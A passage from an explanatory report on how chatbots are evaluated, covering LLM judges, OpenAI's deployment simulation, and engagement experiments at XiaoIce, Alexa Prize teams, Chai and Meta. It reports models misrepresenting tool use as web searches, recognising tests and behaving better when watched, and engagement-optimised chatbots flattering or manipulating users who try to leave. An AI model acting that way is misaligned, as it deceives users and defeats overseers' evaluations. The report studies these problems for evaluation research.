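| METEOR (also accepts synonyms) | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Average of word meanings, as numbers | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Half of the volunteers against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the Ubuntu correlations for the automatic scores is statistically significant. The two halves of the volunteer group agreed almost perfectly, so arbitrary tastes don't explain the low figures. The best Twitter result, BLEU-2's correlation of 0.36, depended partly on trivial matches and fell to 0.20 when the researchers removed punctuation and very common words.

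As with suggested replies, a sensible answer can score 0 because it shares no words with the stored one. Yet these scores can still look convincing. On the Ubuntu data, one model scored 0.650 and another 0.536 on one of the meaning-based measures, with margins of error of only 0.003. The difference was certainly not due to chance, but the scores had no detectable relation to what people thought of the answers.

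For suggested replies, Zhang and colleagues found that a weighted ROUGE score tracked clicks better than the other offline scores they tried. The two findings are compatible. Suggested replies are short and formulaic, so a good one has a fair chance of matching what the user wrote, and the system gets three attempts. A click-through rate also averages over many messages, which removes much of the noise in scores for single answers. Liu and colleagues expected word overlap to work better on more constrained tasks, though they hadn't tested this.

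### How to build an LLM judge

Developers start by deciding what the judge should look for. A judge can more easily be consistent when answering a specific question, such as "Does the chatbot claim to have done something it hasn't done?", than when answering "Is this a good answer?" The judge's instructions have to define the fault, settle borderline cases and specify the form of the verdict. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used instructions for 20 separate faults in OpenAI's models, and the judge considered only the chatbot's latest answer. Some judges also need outside information. OpenAI's system card (a public report on its tests of a model) for an August update to ChatGPT, *GPT-5.6* (2026), describes a judge that can search the web to check factual claims.

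People then label a sample of answers using the same instructions, without seeing the judge's verdicts. When their labels differ from the judge's, developers read the answer and often find that the instructions were unclear. After revising the instructions, they need a fresh sample, because instructions adjusted to fit one set of answers will seem to work better on that set than they do in general.

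The simplest check is the agreement rate, the share of answers on which the judge and the people give the same verdict. It means little when faults are rare. If 2% of answers are bad, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 98% of the time. Two other rates are more informative:

sensitivity = bad answers flagged ÷ all bad answers

specificity = good answers passed ÷ all good answers.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging a judge's sensitivity and specificity. A judge that passes every answer has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

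Disagreement among people also limits, in practice, how often a judge can agree with them. Google's crowd workers agreed with each other on whether Meena's answers made sense only 76% of the time, so 80% agreement between a judge and a single worker would have been a good result. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that its judge for fabricated facts has lower precision, meaning that more of its flags are false alarms, but doesn't give the figure, so readers can't correct for the errors.

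### Order, length and self-preference

A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, swapping the order. If the new version wins 70% of comparisons when its answer comes first and 44% when it comes second, its average win rate is 57%. Running only the comparisons with its answer first would greatly exaggerate its lead.

Judges may also reward length. OpenAI found this with HealthBench, a test that awards points when answers about health meet written criteria, because a longer answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI ran several models at different levels of verbosity, estimated how many points the extra text added, and now deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Shorter answers gain points at the same rate.

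This correction can reverse a result. Of the eight models in the July card, GPT-5.1 had the highest uncorrected HealthBench score, 64.2, with answers averaging 4,222 characters. After the correction, its score was the lowest, at 50.9. GPT-5.2's score fell from 60.7 to 56.8. Like Arena's adjustment for length, the correction may overcorrect.

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour text like its own. Developers can guard against it by using a judge from another model family, or by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels separately for each model it grades. Comparing with human labels is the more direct check, because models from different families can favour the same kinds of text.

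### Correcting the judge's count

Once developers know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate how many answers are really bad. Suppose a judge catches 80% of bad answers, wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and flags 6.5% of all answers. If the true rate of bad answers is r, then

0.065 = 0.80 × r + 0.05 × (1 − r)

r = (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02.

The true rate of bad answers is 2%, or 20 in 1,000. The judge flags 16 of those 20, but it also flags 49 of the 980 good answers, so about three-quarters of its 65 flags are false alarms.

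The estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. With the same 6.5% of answers flagged, the estimated true rate is 3.3% if the judge wrongly flags 4% of good answers instead of 5%, and 0.7% if it wrongly flags 6%. Checking the judge on 400 good answers would leave a margin of error of about two percentage points on the false-alarm rate, which is far too wide here. To narrow it to half a point, people would have to label about 7,300 good answers.

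Judging errors also shrink the measured differences between models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. With this judge, a model that gets everything wrong scores 30% and a perfect one scores 90%, so a real improvement of 10 percentage points appears as 6.

Comparing two models is harder still if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose that 2% of both models' answers are bad, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of the old model's good answers and 6% of the new one's, perhaps because of the new model's style. Applying the old model's correction to both would give the new model an estimated rate of 3.3%, wrongly suggesting that it is much worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against using one correction for several models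 by default, and warns that a small remaining bias can make the worse model look better when two models are close.

### Where the test conversations come from

The cheapest source of prompts is a fixed set that developers reuse for every model. Such sets eventually become too easy. In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, o3 scored 1.00, the highest possible score, on avoiding forbidden answers about hate, violent crime and several other subjects. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI described this test as "relatively saturated" and added a harder one, Production Benchmarks, which it had introduced with ChatGPT agent.

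Production Benchmarks draw on real use of ChatGPT, but OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled imperfectly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the challenging prompts about violence, while Williams and colleagues later found such failures in about 0.014% of answers in use (13.7 per 100,000).

Testing on cases that old models failed can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of prompts, but on different ones. A test made from the first model's failures will make the second look far better. OpenAI's August card includes a test of this kind, based on conversations in which users had reported factual errors. On it, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. The reduction was about the same on general factual questions and on difficult medical, legal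 and financial ones, so selection probably does not explain the whole improvement. In September 2026, OpenAI was still using challenging requests from production to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers can also write scenarios themselves, including situations that have never occurred in use. A scripted conversation becomes unrealistic once the chatbot gives an answer the script's writer didn't expect. To solve this problem, developers can have another model play the user and respond to whatever the chatbot writes. OpenAI uses these simulated users for long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and has them make it hard for the chatbot to follow its rules. A judge then checks every answer in the conversation.

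In the August test, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers about self-harm were acceptable, a statistically significant drop from 96.7% for the model it replaced. But OpenAI found no increase in bad answers on that subject in its experiment on live users. The simulated users may have been unrealistically difficult, or the live experiment may have had too few relevant conversations to detect an increase. By the standard formula, detecting a rise from 4 to 8 bad answers per 100,000 would require grading about 590,000 answers in each group. OpenAI released the update and said it would investigate why the results differed.

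### Replaying real conversations

Neither hard prompts nor simulated users can show how often a fault will occur in ordinary use. OpenAI therefore developed a method called deployment simulation, which takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next answer. Judges count the faults, and an automated audit searches for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. After release, the same judges grade the new model's real conversations, so the company can check how well the simulation predicted the faults.

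Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5 models from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in faults per 100,000 answers. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the browser tool as a calculator but presents this to the user as a search.

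| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, as forecast. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21 and got the direction of change wrong. Across all the releases studied, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 would typically correspond to a real rate of about 7 or 15.

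Replays were good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a forbidden kind of content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replays predicted the direction in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts in 7, about as many as guessing would. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test couldn't predict any change.

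A much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2, did about as well overall. The replays were more accurate for 11 of the 20 faults and less accurate for the other 9, and their average score was not significantly better (p = 0.66). They were more accurate for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but nobody knows before release which faults those will be. The correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates is less impressive than it looks, because some faults are a hundred times more common than others and GPT-5.2's rates would reflect that too.

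Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They improved the method after the release and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. This prevented them from fitting the forecasts to the results, but the improved forecasts came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding on the release. The first set was not significantly better than the challenging prompts (p = 0.13).

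The researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations to find the source of the errors. Any large difference from its real behaviour had to come from the test setup, not from changes in what users asked. The setup caused most of the biggest errors, and without the error it introduced, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can make a setup more realistic, but they can't control what users will ask.

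Tools are the hardest part to reproduce. An unreleased model shouldn't delete real files during a test, so OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses. In a test with coding agents, a detector was given a real run and an imitated one and had to pick the real one. It mistook the imitated run for the real one 49.5% of the time when the imitating model had access to the original code and records of earlier tool use, and 11.6% of the time when it didn't.

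Replays also cover only a single answer, so they don't show how users would react to it. OpenAI doesn't expect replays to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The same judges produce both the forecast and the figure used to check it, so a fault they consistently overlook would be missing from both.

In the July card, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce forbidden sexual content in about 0.07% of answers, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5, and judged this acceptable. It couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the method too much, and a forecast that can't be checked loses much of its advantage over an ordinary test score. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the attention to real traffic but complained that many figures couldn't be compared with those in earlier cards.

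Outsiders don't have OpenAI's traffic, but they can replay public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) explore this approach in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* Williams and colleagues also tried it, using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which researchers collected in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted from WildChat which of two models would have the lower fault rate 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable to settle a close comparison.

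### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave better in a test than in use if it can tell the two apart. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. This awareness can grow during training. In one model discussed in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the rate of test awareness rose from 2% in an early version to 20.6% in a late one.

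Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure whether GPT-5.2 recognized tests. They gave a separate copy of the model a finished conversation and asked whether it came from a test. They also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 had written before its answers for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test and, separately, for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how others would oversee or grade it.

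| | Real use | Replays | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76.0% |

Replays were almost indistinguishable from real use by the first measure. Many of the real conversations that the detector misclassified as tests came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

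The comparison with other tests overstates the advantage for ordinary chatbot testing. Those other tests were mathematics problems, coding tasks and artificial situations designed to tempt a model to misbehave, and the detector relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. OpenAI notes that many of its usual tests already come from real traffic and don't have this problem.

A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. A better experiment would suppress the recognition and see what changes. According to the Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by weakening internal features linked to suspicion of a test, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. If those figures are right, the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Searching other models' written reasoning can't rule out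 the same effect, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

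## Measuring chatbot engagement in live experiments

Unlike a replay, an A/B test can show whether users keep talking, give up or come back the next day. Developers can count taps on suggested replies, but no single user action marks success for a chatbot. Microsoft counted the turns in each XiaoIce session, a university team in Amazon's Alexa Prize asked users for a score, and Chai measured conversation length and the share of users who returned.

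### XiaoIce and turns per session

Developers of a ticket-booking chatbot can count completed bookings. A companion has no such task. Zhou and colleagues also rejected the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, because it doesn't measure a long-term emotional connection. Their main measure was

conversation turns per session (CPS) = all conversation turns ÷ number of sessions.

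XiaoIce's team measured engagement in conversation-turns per session (CPS), where a turn is a message from the user and XiaoIce's reply. Bland questions can prolong a conversation while putting users off, so the team averaged CPS over millions of users and a period of typically one to six months. They expected useful skills to shorten conversations at first but make users trust XiaoIce more.

Averaging CPS over a long period doesn't remove every way of gaming it. Suppose half of all sessions last 30 turns and the other half last 10, so that CPS is 20. If the people with short sessions get annoyed and leave for good, CPS rises to 30. Microsoft therefore needed its second measure, the number of active users, to tell whether a higher CPS was an improvement.

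| Generation | Launch | CPS | Active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million |
| 2nd | July 2014 | 7 | 5 million |
| 3rd | August 2015 | 19 | 20 million |
| 4th | August 2016 | 23 | 150 million |
| 5th | August 2017 | 23 | 500 million |
| 6th | July 2018 | 23 | 660 million |

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues give a CPS of 1 to 3 for digital assistants and 9 for conversations between people. Microsoft also added images and voice and launched XiaoIce in more countries during the years when CPS rose from 5 to 23, so the rise isn't an experimental result. In the last column, "active" means subscribed, so the figures don't show how many people used XiaoIce in a given month.

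The A/B tests of single features are better evidence. A component that changed the subject when a user seemed bored added 0.5 turns to ordinary chat in a one-month test. Drawing replies from more sources also added 0.5 turns in a two-week test. Comments on users' pictures doubled CPS in conversations that contained images. None of these results comes with a margin of error.

A module for recognising users' emotions didn't significantly change CPS, but the number of active users on the social network Weibo rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. Zhou and colleagues credit the module with the increase, but they give no figure for a control group, so publicity or Weibo's own growth could explain much of it.

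Most of XiaoIce's 230 skills, such as telling a children's story, were too specialised to affect conversation-turns per session (CPS). Microsoft recruited people to try each skill before releasing it, then counted how many people used it and how often. If a skill did badly, Microsoft could withdraw it.

### Asking Alexa users for a score

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes the University of Montreal's entry for the Alexa Prize. People talked to the chatbot through Amazon's Echo speaker and could then give it a score from 1 to 5. Each of its 22 components could propose a reply, and a dialogue policy chose among the proposals. The team wanted to know which policy users preferred.

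The system randomly assigned each user to a policy at the start of a conversation. The team tested all the policies at the same time because the people who talk to a speaker on a weekday morning differ from those who do on a Saturday night. If one policy had run in July and another in September, the school holidays might have caused the difference in scores.

The team also discarded scores from returning users, who might score a conversation generously because they had enjoyed an earlier one, or might have more free time or more patience with chatbots. This also meant that each person counted only once. But the remaining scores cover only first conversations, so they can't show which policy people would still like after a month.

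These precautions don't solve the problem of users who give no score. Serban and colleagues ignored these users' conversations and acknowledged that the users had probably been dissatisfied or had wanted something else, such as music or a quiz. Random assignment doesn't help, because people decide whether to leave a score after experiencing the policy.

Suppose 100 people try each of two policies, and satisfied users would score a policy 4 while dissatisfied users would score it 2. Policy A satisfies 50 people, so its true average is 3.0. Policy B satisfies 40, so its true average is 2.8. If all the satisfied users leave a score, but only 25 of A's dissatisfied users and 10 of B's do, the recorded averages are 3.3 for A and 3.6 for B. The worse policy gets the higher recorded average because more of its dissatisfied users left without scoring it. Serban and colleagues suggest having outsiders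 rate every conversation, which would supply the missing scores but replace users' opinions with other people's.

The first experiment compared six policies, with about 200 scores for each. The two best policies then went through two more rounds. One tended to choose specific replies that might go wrong, while the other tended to choose safe, generic ones. Length in the table is the average number of messages per conversation, counting both sides.

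| Period in 2017 | Bold: score | Cautious: score | Bold: length | Cautious: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July to 6 August | 3.15 | 2.86 | 30.3 | 37.5 |
| 6 to 15 August | 2.92 | 3.06 | 31.8 | 34.5 |
| 15 to 21 August | 3.06 | 3.03 | 33.7 | 30.9 |

In the first period, the bold policy scored significantly higher than each of the other five, but only in a one-sided test that did not correct for making five comparisons. A week later it had fallen behind. Serban and colleagues suggest that fewer children were using the system as the school year began, and that more users had tried rival chatbots and expected more. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)*, Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018) add that they had made minor improvements between the first two rounds.

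The average of the three differences, weighted by their precision, puts the cautious policy ahead by only 0.01 points, although the first round alone suggested a clear winner. Chance alone would make the three results vary this much only about 4% of the time, so the change in users may well have mattered, but the evidence is weak.

### Chai's two measures

Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. They measured the first effect by

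mean conversation length = all user messages ÷ number of conversations,

and the second by retention, the share of new users who are active a given number of days after their first conversation.

They used the same idea to improve the chatbot. For every message, it wrote four possible replies, and a reward model picked the one to send. The team trained that model on users' behaviour. One version counted a reply as good if the user carried on talking, and another if the user didn't press the button that asks for a different reply. Explicit ratings were less useful, since 84% of them were the top score of four stars.

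A length test normally took only 12 hours and included new and existing users. If a version beat the previous best on length, the team ran a 30-day retention test with at least 10,000 new users in each group. The retention test was more demanding because every user had to keep the same version for the whole month.

The abstract reports that conversations became up to 70% longer and that retention rose by more than 30%, but these results come from different versions. The version that raised retention by 30% lengthened conversations by 17%. The largest increase in length in the detailed results is 54%, from a version that also used a better underlying chatbot. The paper also contains placeholders such as "X%" where numbers should be, which is another reason not to rely on its exact figures.

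The most informative experiment compared three reward models with a control group that had none.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 percentage points. The model that lengthened conversations most did least for retention. Chai's usual procedure would probably not have revealed this, because a version that lengthens conversations by only 3.6% is unlikely to beat the previous best and qualify for a retention test. Conversation length is an easy way to choose candidates, but here it would have ranked them in the wrong order for retention.

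Length is also awkward to average. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, while 0.1% had more than 5,000. A few extreme conversations could decide the result of a test, so Irvine and colleagues excluded all those longer than 100 messages. But this cutoff can make a better chatbot look worse. Suppose three conversations have 10, 20 and 90 messages, an average of 40. If a better chatbot extends the last one to 110 messages, that conversation is excluded and the average falls to 15.

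Conversation length also depends on factors other than what the chatbot says. Chai limited non-paying users to 70 messages a day, and many conversations stopped exactly at that limit. When the team delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. A slower model with better answers could therefore lose the test because of its speed.

### How retention falls over time

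Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Is All You Need*, a follow-up from Chai, write retention on day k as

R(k) = S(k) / |G|,

where |G| is the number of new users assigned to a version and S(k) is the number of them who use the chatbot on day k. Somebody who skips day 7 and returns on day 8 counts on day 8, so R(k) isn't the share of users who have never left. The paper describes the usual decline with the curve

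R(k) = R(1) × k^β,

where β is negative. The closer β is to zero, the more slowly users drift away.

Suppose Chai gives each of two versions to 10,000 new users, and 4,000 in each group return on day 1. The current version has a β of −0.50 and the new one −0.45.

| | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of the current version | 4,000 | 1,512 | 730 |
| Users of the new version | 4,000 | 1,666 | 866 |
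| Lift | 0% | 10% | 19% |

A one-day test would show no difference between the versions. After a month, retention is 8.7% instead of 7.3%, a lift of 19% but only 1.4 percentage points. Irvine and colleagues also saw the lift grow with all three of their reward models, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of days. The later curve fits this growth better than the exponential decay they inferred from it, because under exponential decay the lift would grow at least in proportion to the number of days.

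Lu and colleagues used these measures to test a chatbot that picked one of three small models at random for each reply. It had higher retention than a version based on OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. One of the small models, Vicuna, started with lower retention than the three-model chatbot but lost users more slowly. They estimate that Vicuna would need about a year to catch up, but this is doubtful because their published curve parameters, taken at face value, imply about a month at most. They also give the group size as 10,000 in one place and 5,000 in another.

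### The dispute over engagement as a goal

People may stay with a chatbot because it is useful or fun, or because it flatters them, drags out its answers or makes them feel bad about leaving. The number of turns, conversation length and user retention rise in all these cases. The objection to using these metrics as goals is that a company will end up with a chatbot that is good at keeping users, whether or not it serves them.

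Choosing updates by retention can make a chatbot more flattering even if nobody at the company wants that. Every update to a language model has side effects, and a company that releases only the updates that do well on retention keeps the side effects that helped. Suppose a company tests 100 equally useful updates, half of which make the chatbot slightly more flattering and half slightly less. If 60% of the first kind and 40% of the second pass the test, the company releases 30 updates that add flattery and 20 that reduce it.

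The argument depends on flattery raising retention in practice. It also depends on the effect building up over many updates, because a single A/B test only determines whether to release one update and so exerts little pressure. Chai's method is more direct because it trained reward models on engagement and then used them to select every reply.

Chat logs show which messages such a method might favour. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs (2026)* examined conversations from participants, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. On average, conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These are correlations in an unusual group of users, and people already absorbed in a conversation may invite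 such messages. But whatever the cause, a reward model that counts a reply as good when the user continues would learn to favour these messages.

Longer conversations can be hard to interpret, even when the chatbot isn't manipulating users into staying. *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy (2025)* reports an A/B test in which a shopping assistant asked customers more about what they wanted before recommending products. Conversations became longer, which the paper counts as a success. Customers may have enjoyed the help, or they may have needed more messages to find the same product. Sales, returns or a short survey would help show which happened.

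One argument for engagement measures is that people don't keep returning to something that wastes their time. Zhou and colleagues make a version of this argument when they accept shorter conversations in exchange for users' trust. Chai's results partly support it. Users came back more often when the reward model was designed to avoid replies they would have rejected than when it was designed to keep them talking. Asking for another reply is a fairly direct sign of dissatisfaction, so the higher retention probably reflected replies that people liked more.

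People can like a chatbot without benefiting from it. In the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked to the sycophantic model were more willing to use it again but less willing to repair a conflict. Retention would have reflected only the first effect. The experiment is stronger evidence than the chat logs because the researchers assigned the models at random, but it measured what people said they would do, not whether they came back.

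The Alexa scores allow a check on length. Averaged over the six policies in the first experiment, users' scores were:

- 3.08 for conversations of fewer than 10 messages
- 2.59 for 10 to 19 messages
- 2.73 for 20 to 39 messages
- 3.12 for 40 or more messages.

The shortest conversations scored about as well as the longest. Some people may have got what they wanted quickly, but missing scores could matter most for these short conversations if unhappy users left early without giving one. The policy with the longest conversations averaged 37.5 messages and scored 2.86, while the best-liked policy averaged 30.3 messages. Serban and colleagues still describe the longer conversations as highly engaging, though they note that some may have consisted of frustrated users repeating themselves.

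*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions (2025)* describes an experiment on why people keep chatting after they try to leave. A chatbot responds manipulatively when a user tries to say goodbye, and the researchers examine whether any extra messages come from curiosity, guilt, anger or enjoyment. An angry user may write more to complain or to correct the chatbot, which would look like engagement in a message count. The researchers expected this engagement to be short-lived, so a brief test would be especially likely to make it look like success.

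Some developers limit their own use of these measures. Zhou and colleagues worried that users might become addicted to XiaoIce. Microsoft ended each session after 30 minutes to make people take a break, and XiaoIce could suggest going to bed to somebody who started a long conversation at 2 a.m. Both probably lowered CPS. Li and colleagues, whose offline score predicts whether a user will return within six hours, write that engagement doesn't measure whether an interaction was good for the person. They therefore never use the score to approve a release. But their live tests also measure engagement, so they can't detect a version that keeps users engaged without helping them. To detect one, a company would have to measure users' well-being in the same experiment.

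### Novelty, short tests and changing users

The novelty effect is people's tendency to use something more because it is new. tianpan.co (2026), an engineering blog, describes an AI feature whose apparent gain disappeared within six weeks and became a loss after three months. The blog provides no data, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Companies can check for the effect by plotting the lift for each day of the test. A steadily shrinking lift suggests a novelty effect, but the lifts in Chai's experiment grew over 30 days. Chai also used only new users in its retention tests, so the chatbot was equally new to both groups.

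Testing on existing users creates a different bias, because people who disliked the current version have already left. A new version that would have suited them may therefore do badly among those who stayed. Testing on new users avoids this problem, but it can't show how a change would affect people who have talked to the same character for a year. A company that cares about both groups needs to test both and report the results separately.

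Many tests are too short to settle these questions. Li and colleagues compare engagement over seven days, and Chai's length tests ran for half a day. A longer observation period doesn't help if the company gives up random assignment. *Sports Agent (2026)* compares a sports chatbot's users in July 2026 with those of an improved version in October. The October users asked 1.36 times as many questions each, and the share who returned exactly seven days after first appearing in the data was 2.39 times as high. But the sports calendar changes a lot between July and October, and people who follow a weekly competition have a good reason to return after exactly seven days. Without a control group in October, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the improvements.

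Averages can also hide differences between groups of users. If a new version raises retention by 2% among adults, who make up 90% of users, and lowers it by 10% among teenagers, overall retention rises by 0.8%, assuming both groups started at the same level. The update then looks like a modest success. The Alexa team saw a possible sign of such differences when conversations that opened with animals, films or food scored 3.17 on average, compared with 2.91 for news and politics. They suspected that many of their users were children, but had no age data to check this. Li and colleagues make no claims about subgroups, but they warn that developers using their offline score could reject a version that helps an underrepresented group but barely changes overall engagement. That version would never reach a live test, so live results could not reveal the mistake.

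## One documented test cycle: Meta's character chatbots, 2024 to 2025

Most published experiments on chatbot engagement test a single change, but a March 2026 report by Nie and colleagues follows Meta's AI characters through 15 versions. It gives scores from before each release and results from live users. Meta built the chatbot behind the characters on its Llama 3.1 model, developed seven versions by the public launch in July 2024, and released eight more between August 2024 and March 2025, three to six weeks apart.

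### From conversations to a new version

Each cycle starts with a sample of conversations from users, checked for personal identifiers, and from internal test chats. Annotators then pick the better of two answers. In static annotation they judge answers to a stored conversation, and in interactive annotation they chat with the character. They also mark answers that break the character's instructions and rewrite some of them.

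Engineers train reward models on these choices. A pointwise reward model scores one answer at a time, while a pairwise one compares two. These models go out of date quickly. The pointwise model trained on data up to September 2024 matched annotators' choices on 60.8% of that month's interactive comparisons, but on only 50.0% to 51.3% of those in the next three batches, about the same as guessing. On static comparisons, its accuracy fell from 72.5% to between 55.8% and 57.5%. Adding each new batch to the training data restored accuracy on that batch, so a company that reuses an old reward model without retraining it may get unreliable test results.

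The reward model then helps train the chatbot, first by picking the best of several candidate answers for it to imitate, and later by supplying the score for reinforcement learning. When engineers chose training conversations with the lowest average scores, romantic and other role-play appeared four times too often, because longer conversations got lower scores regardless of quality. They switched to conversations in which the scores of alternative answers varied most. In one live test, training on conversations with the latest version of the chatbot instead of older ones raised engagement per active user by 10.6%.

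### Comparing versions before release

Before a release, Meta runs standard benchmarks, counts specific faults such as wrongful refusals, and calculates how often the reward model scores the new version above the old one. Human annotators also compare the two versions by chatting with a character. At every turn, the annotator sees an answer from each version and picks the better one. The system then randomly chooses which of the two answers stays in the conversation, regardless of the annotator's choice.

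If the preferred answer always stayed in the conversation, the stronger version would write most of it and the weaker one would have to continue in the other's style. That would distort the comparison, because language models imitate earlier text. Nie and colleagues saw this imitation when they hid all emojis from the reward model so that it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying them from earlier messages.

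Because of the random choice, each version writes only about half of the chatbot's replies, so a habit that builds up over many turns, such as Meena's repeated wish to visit Japan, will be less obvious than in real use.

Before launch, annotators preferred each new version to its predecessor in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. By Lee's formula, reliably detecting a 50.2% win rate takes more than 650,000 comparisons, so the smallest of these gains is weak evidence of improvement by itself. Progress is clearer against a fixed opponent, OpenAI's GPT-4o, where the win rate rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7. Combining the four version-to-version win rates with the Bradley-Terry formula predicts about 43% for version 7, so most of the progress was probably real, though annotators still preferred GPT-4o more often.

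Versions 2 to 7 had an average win rate of 56.3% when judged by the reward model and 51.3% when judged by human annotators. Part of that gap may come from noise in the human judgements, which pulls win rates towards 50%.

### How much raters' disagreement hides

To measure the effect of that noise, Meta had three annotators judge each pair in a sample from user traffic. It trained some reward models on the pairs where all three agreed and others on one randomly chosen label per pair, then tested them all against both kinds of label.

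| Reward model and test labels | Before training | Trained on agreed labels | Trained on single labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, all three agree | 66.84% | 70.86% | 70.96% |
| Pointwise, single label | 59.01% | 59.02% | 60.18% |
| Pairwise, all three agree | 67.08% | 72.87% | 72.50% |
| Pairwise, single label | 59.10% | 60.60% | 60.70% |

The pointwise model trained on agreed labels improved by 4 percentage points when tested on agreed labels, but by only 0.01 points when tested on single labels. A team with only one label per pair would have concluded that the training had achieved nothing. Noise did much less harm in the training data, where single labels worked about as well as agreed ones. With a limited budget, it therefore makes sense to collect single labels for training and pay for three labels per pair only in the test set.

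Noise may not be the whole explanation, because random errors should shrink a gain, as they did for the pairwise model, rather than erase it. The pointwise model may also have become slightly worse on pairs the annotators disagreed on. Leaving those pairs out makes progress easier to see but removes the cases where people want different things from a character. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that engagement quality is subjective.

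### Breadth and depth

A version then goes into a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. Meta judges it by two measures:

engagement breadth = the average, over all users in the group, of (periods in which the user was active ÷ all periods in the test)

engagement depth = total engagement ÷ number of users with any engagement.

The periods appear to be days. Despite its name, breadth can rise without any additional users. If 50 of 100 users are active on two days out of seven, breadth is 14%. If the same 50 are active on three days, it is 21%.

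Depth can fall even when people use the product more. Suppose 50 of 100 users are active for 20 minutes each. A new version keeps all 50 at 20 minutes and attracts ten more, who stay for five minutes each. Total use rises by 5%, from 1,000 to 1,050 minutes, but depth falls by 12.5%, from 20 minutes to 1,050/60 = 17.5. The reverse is more worrying for a company that wants depth to rise, because driving those ten light users away would increase it by 14%.

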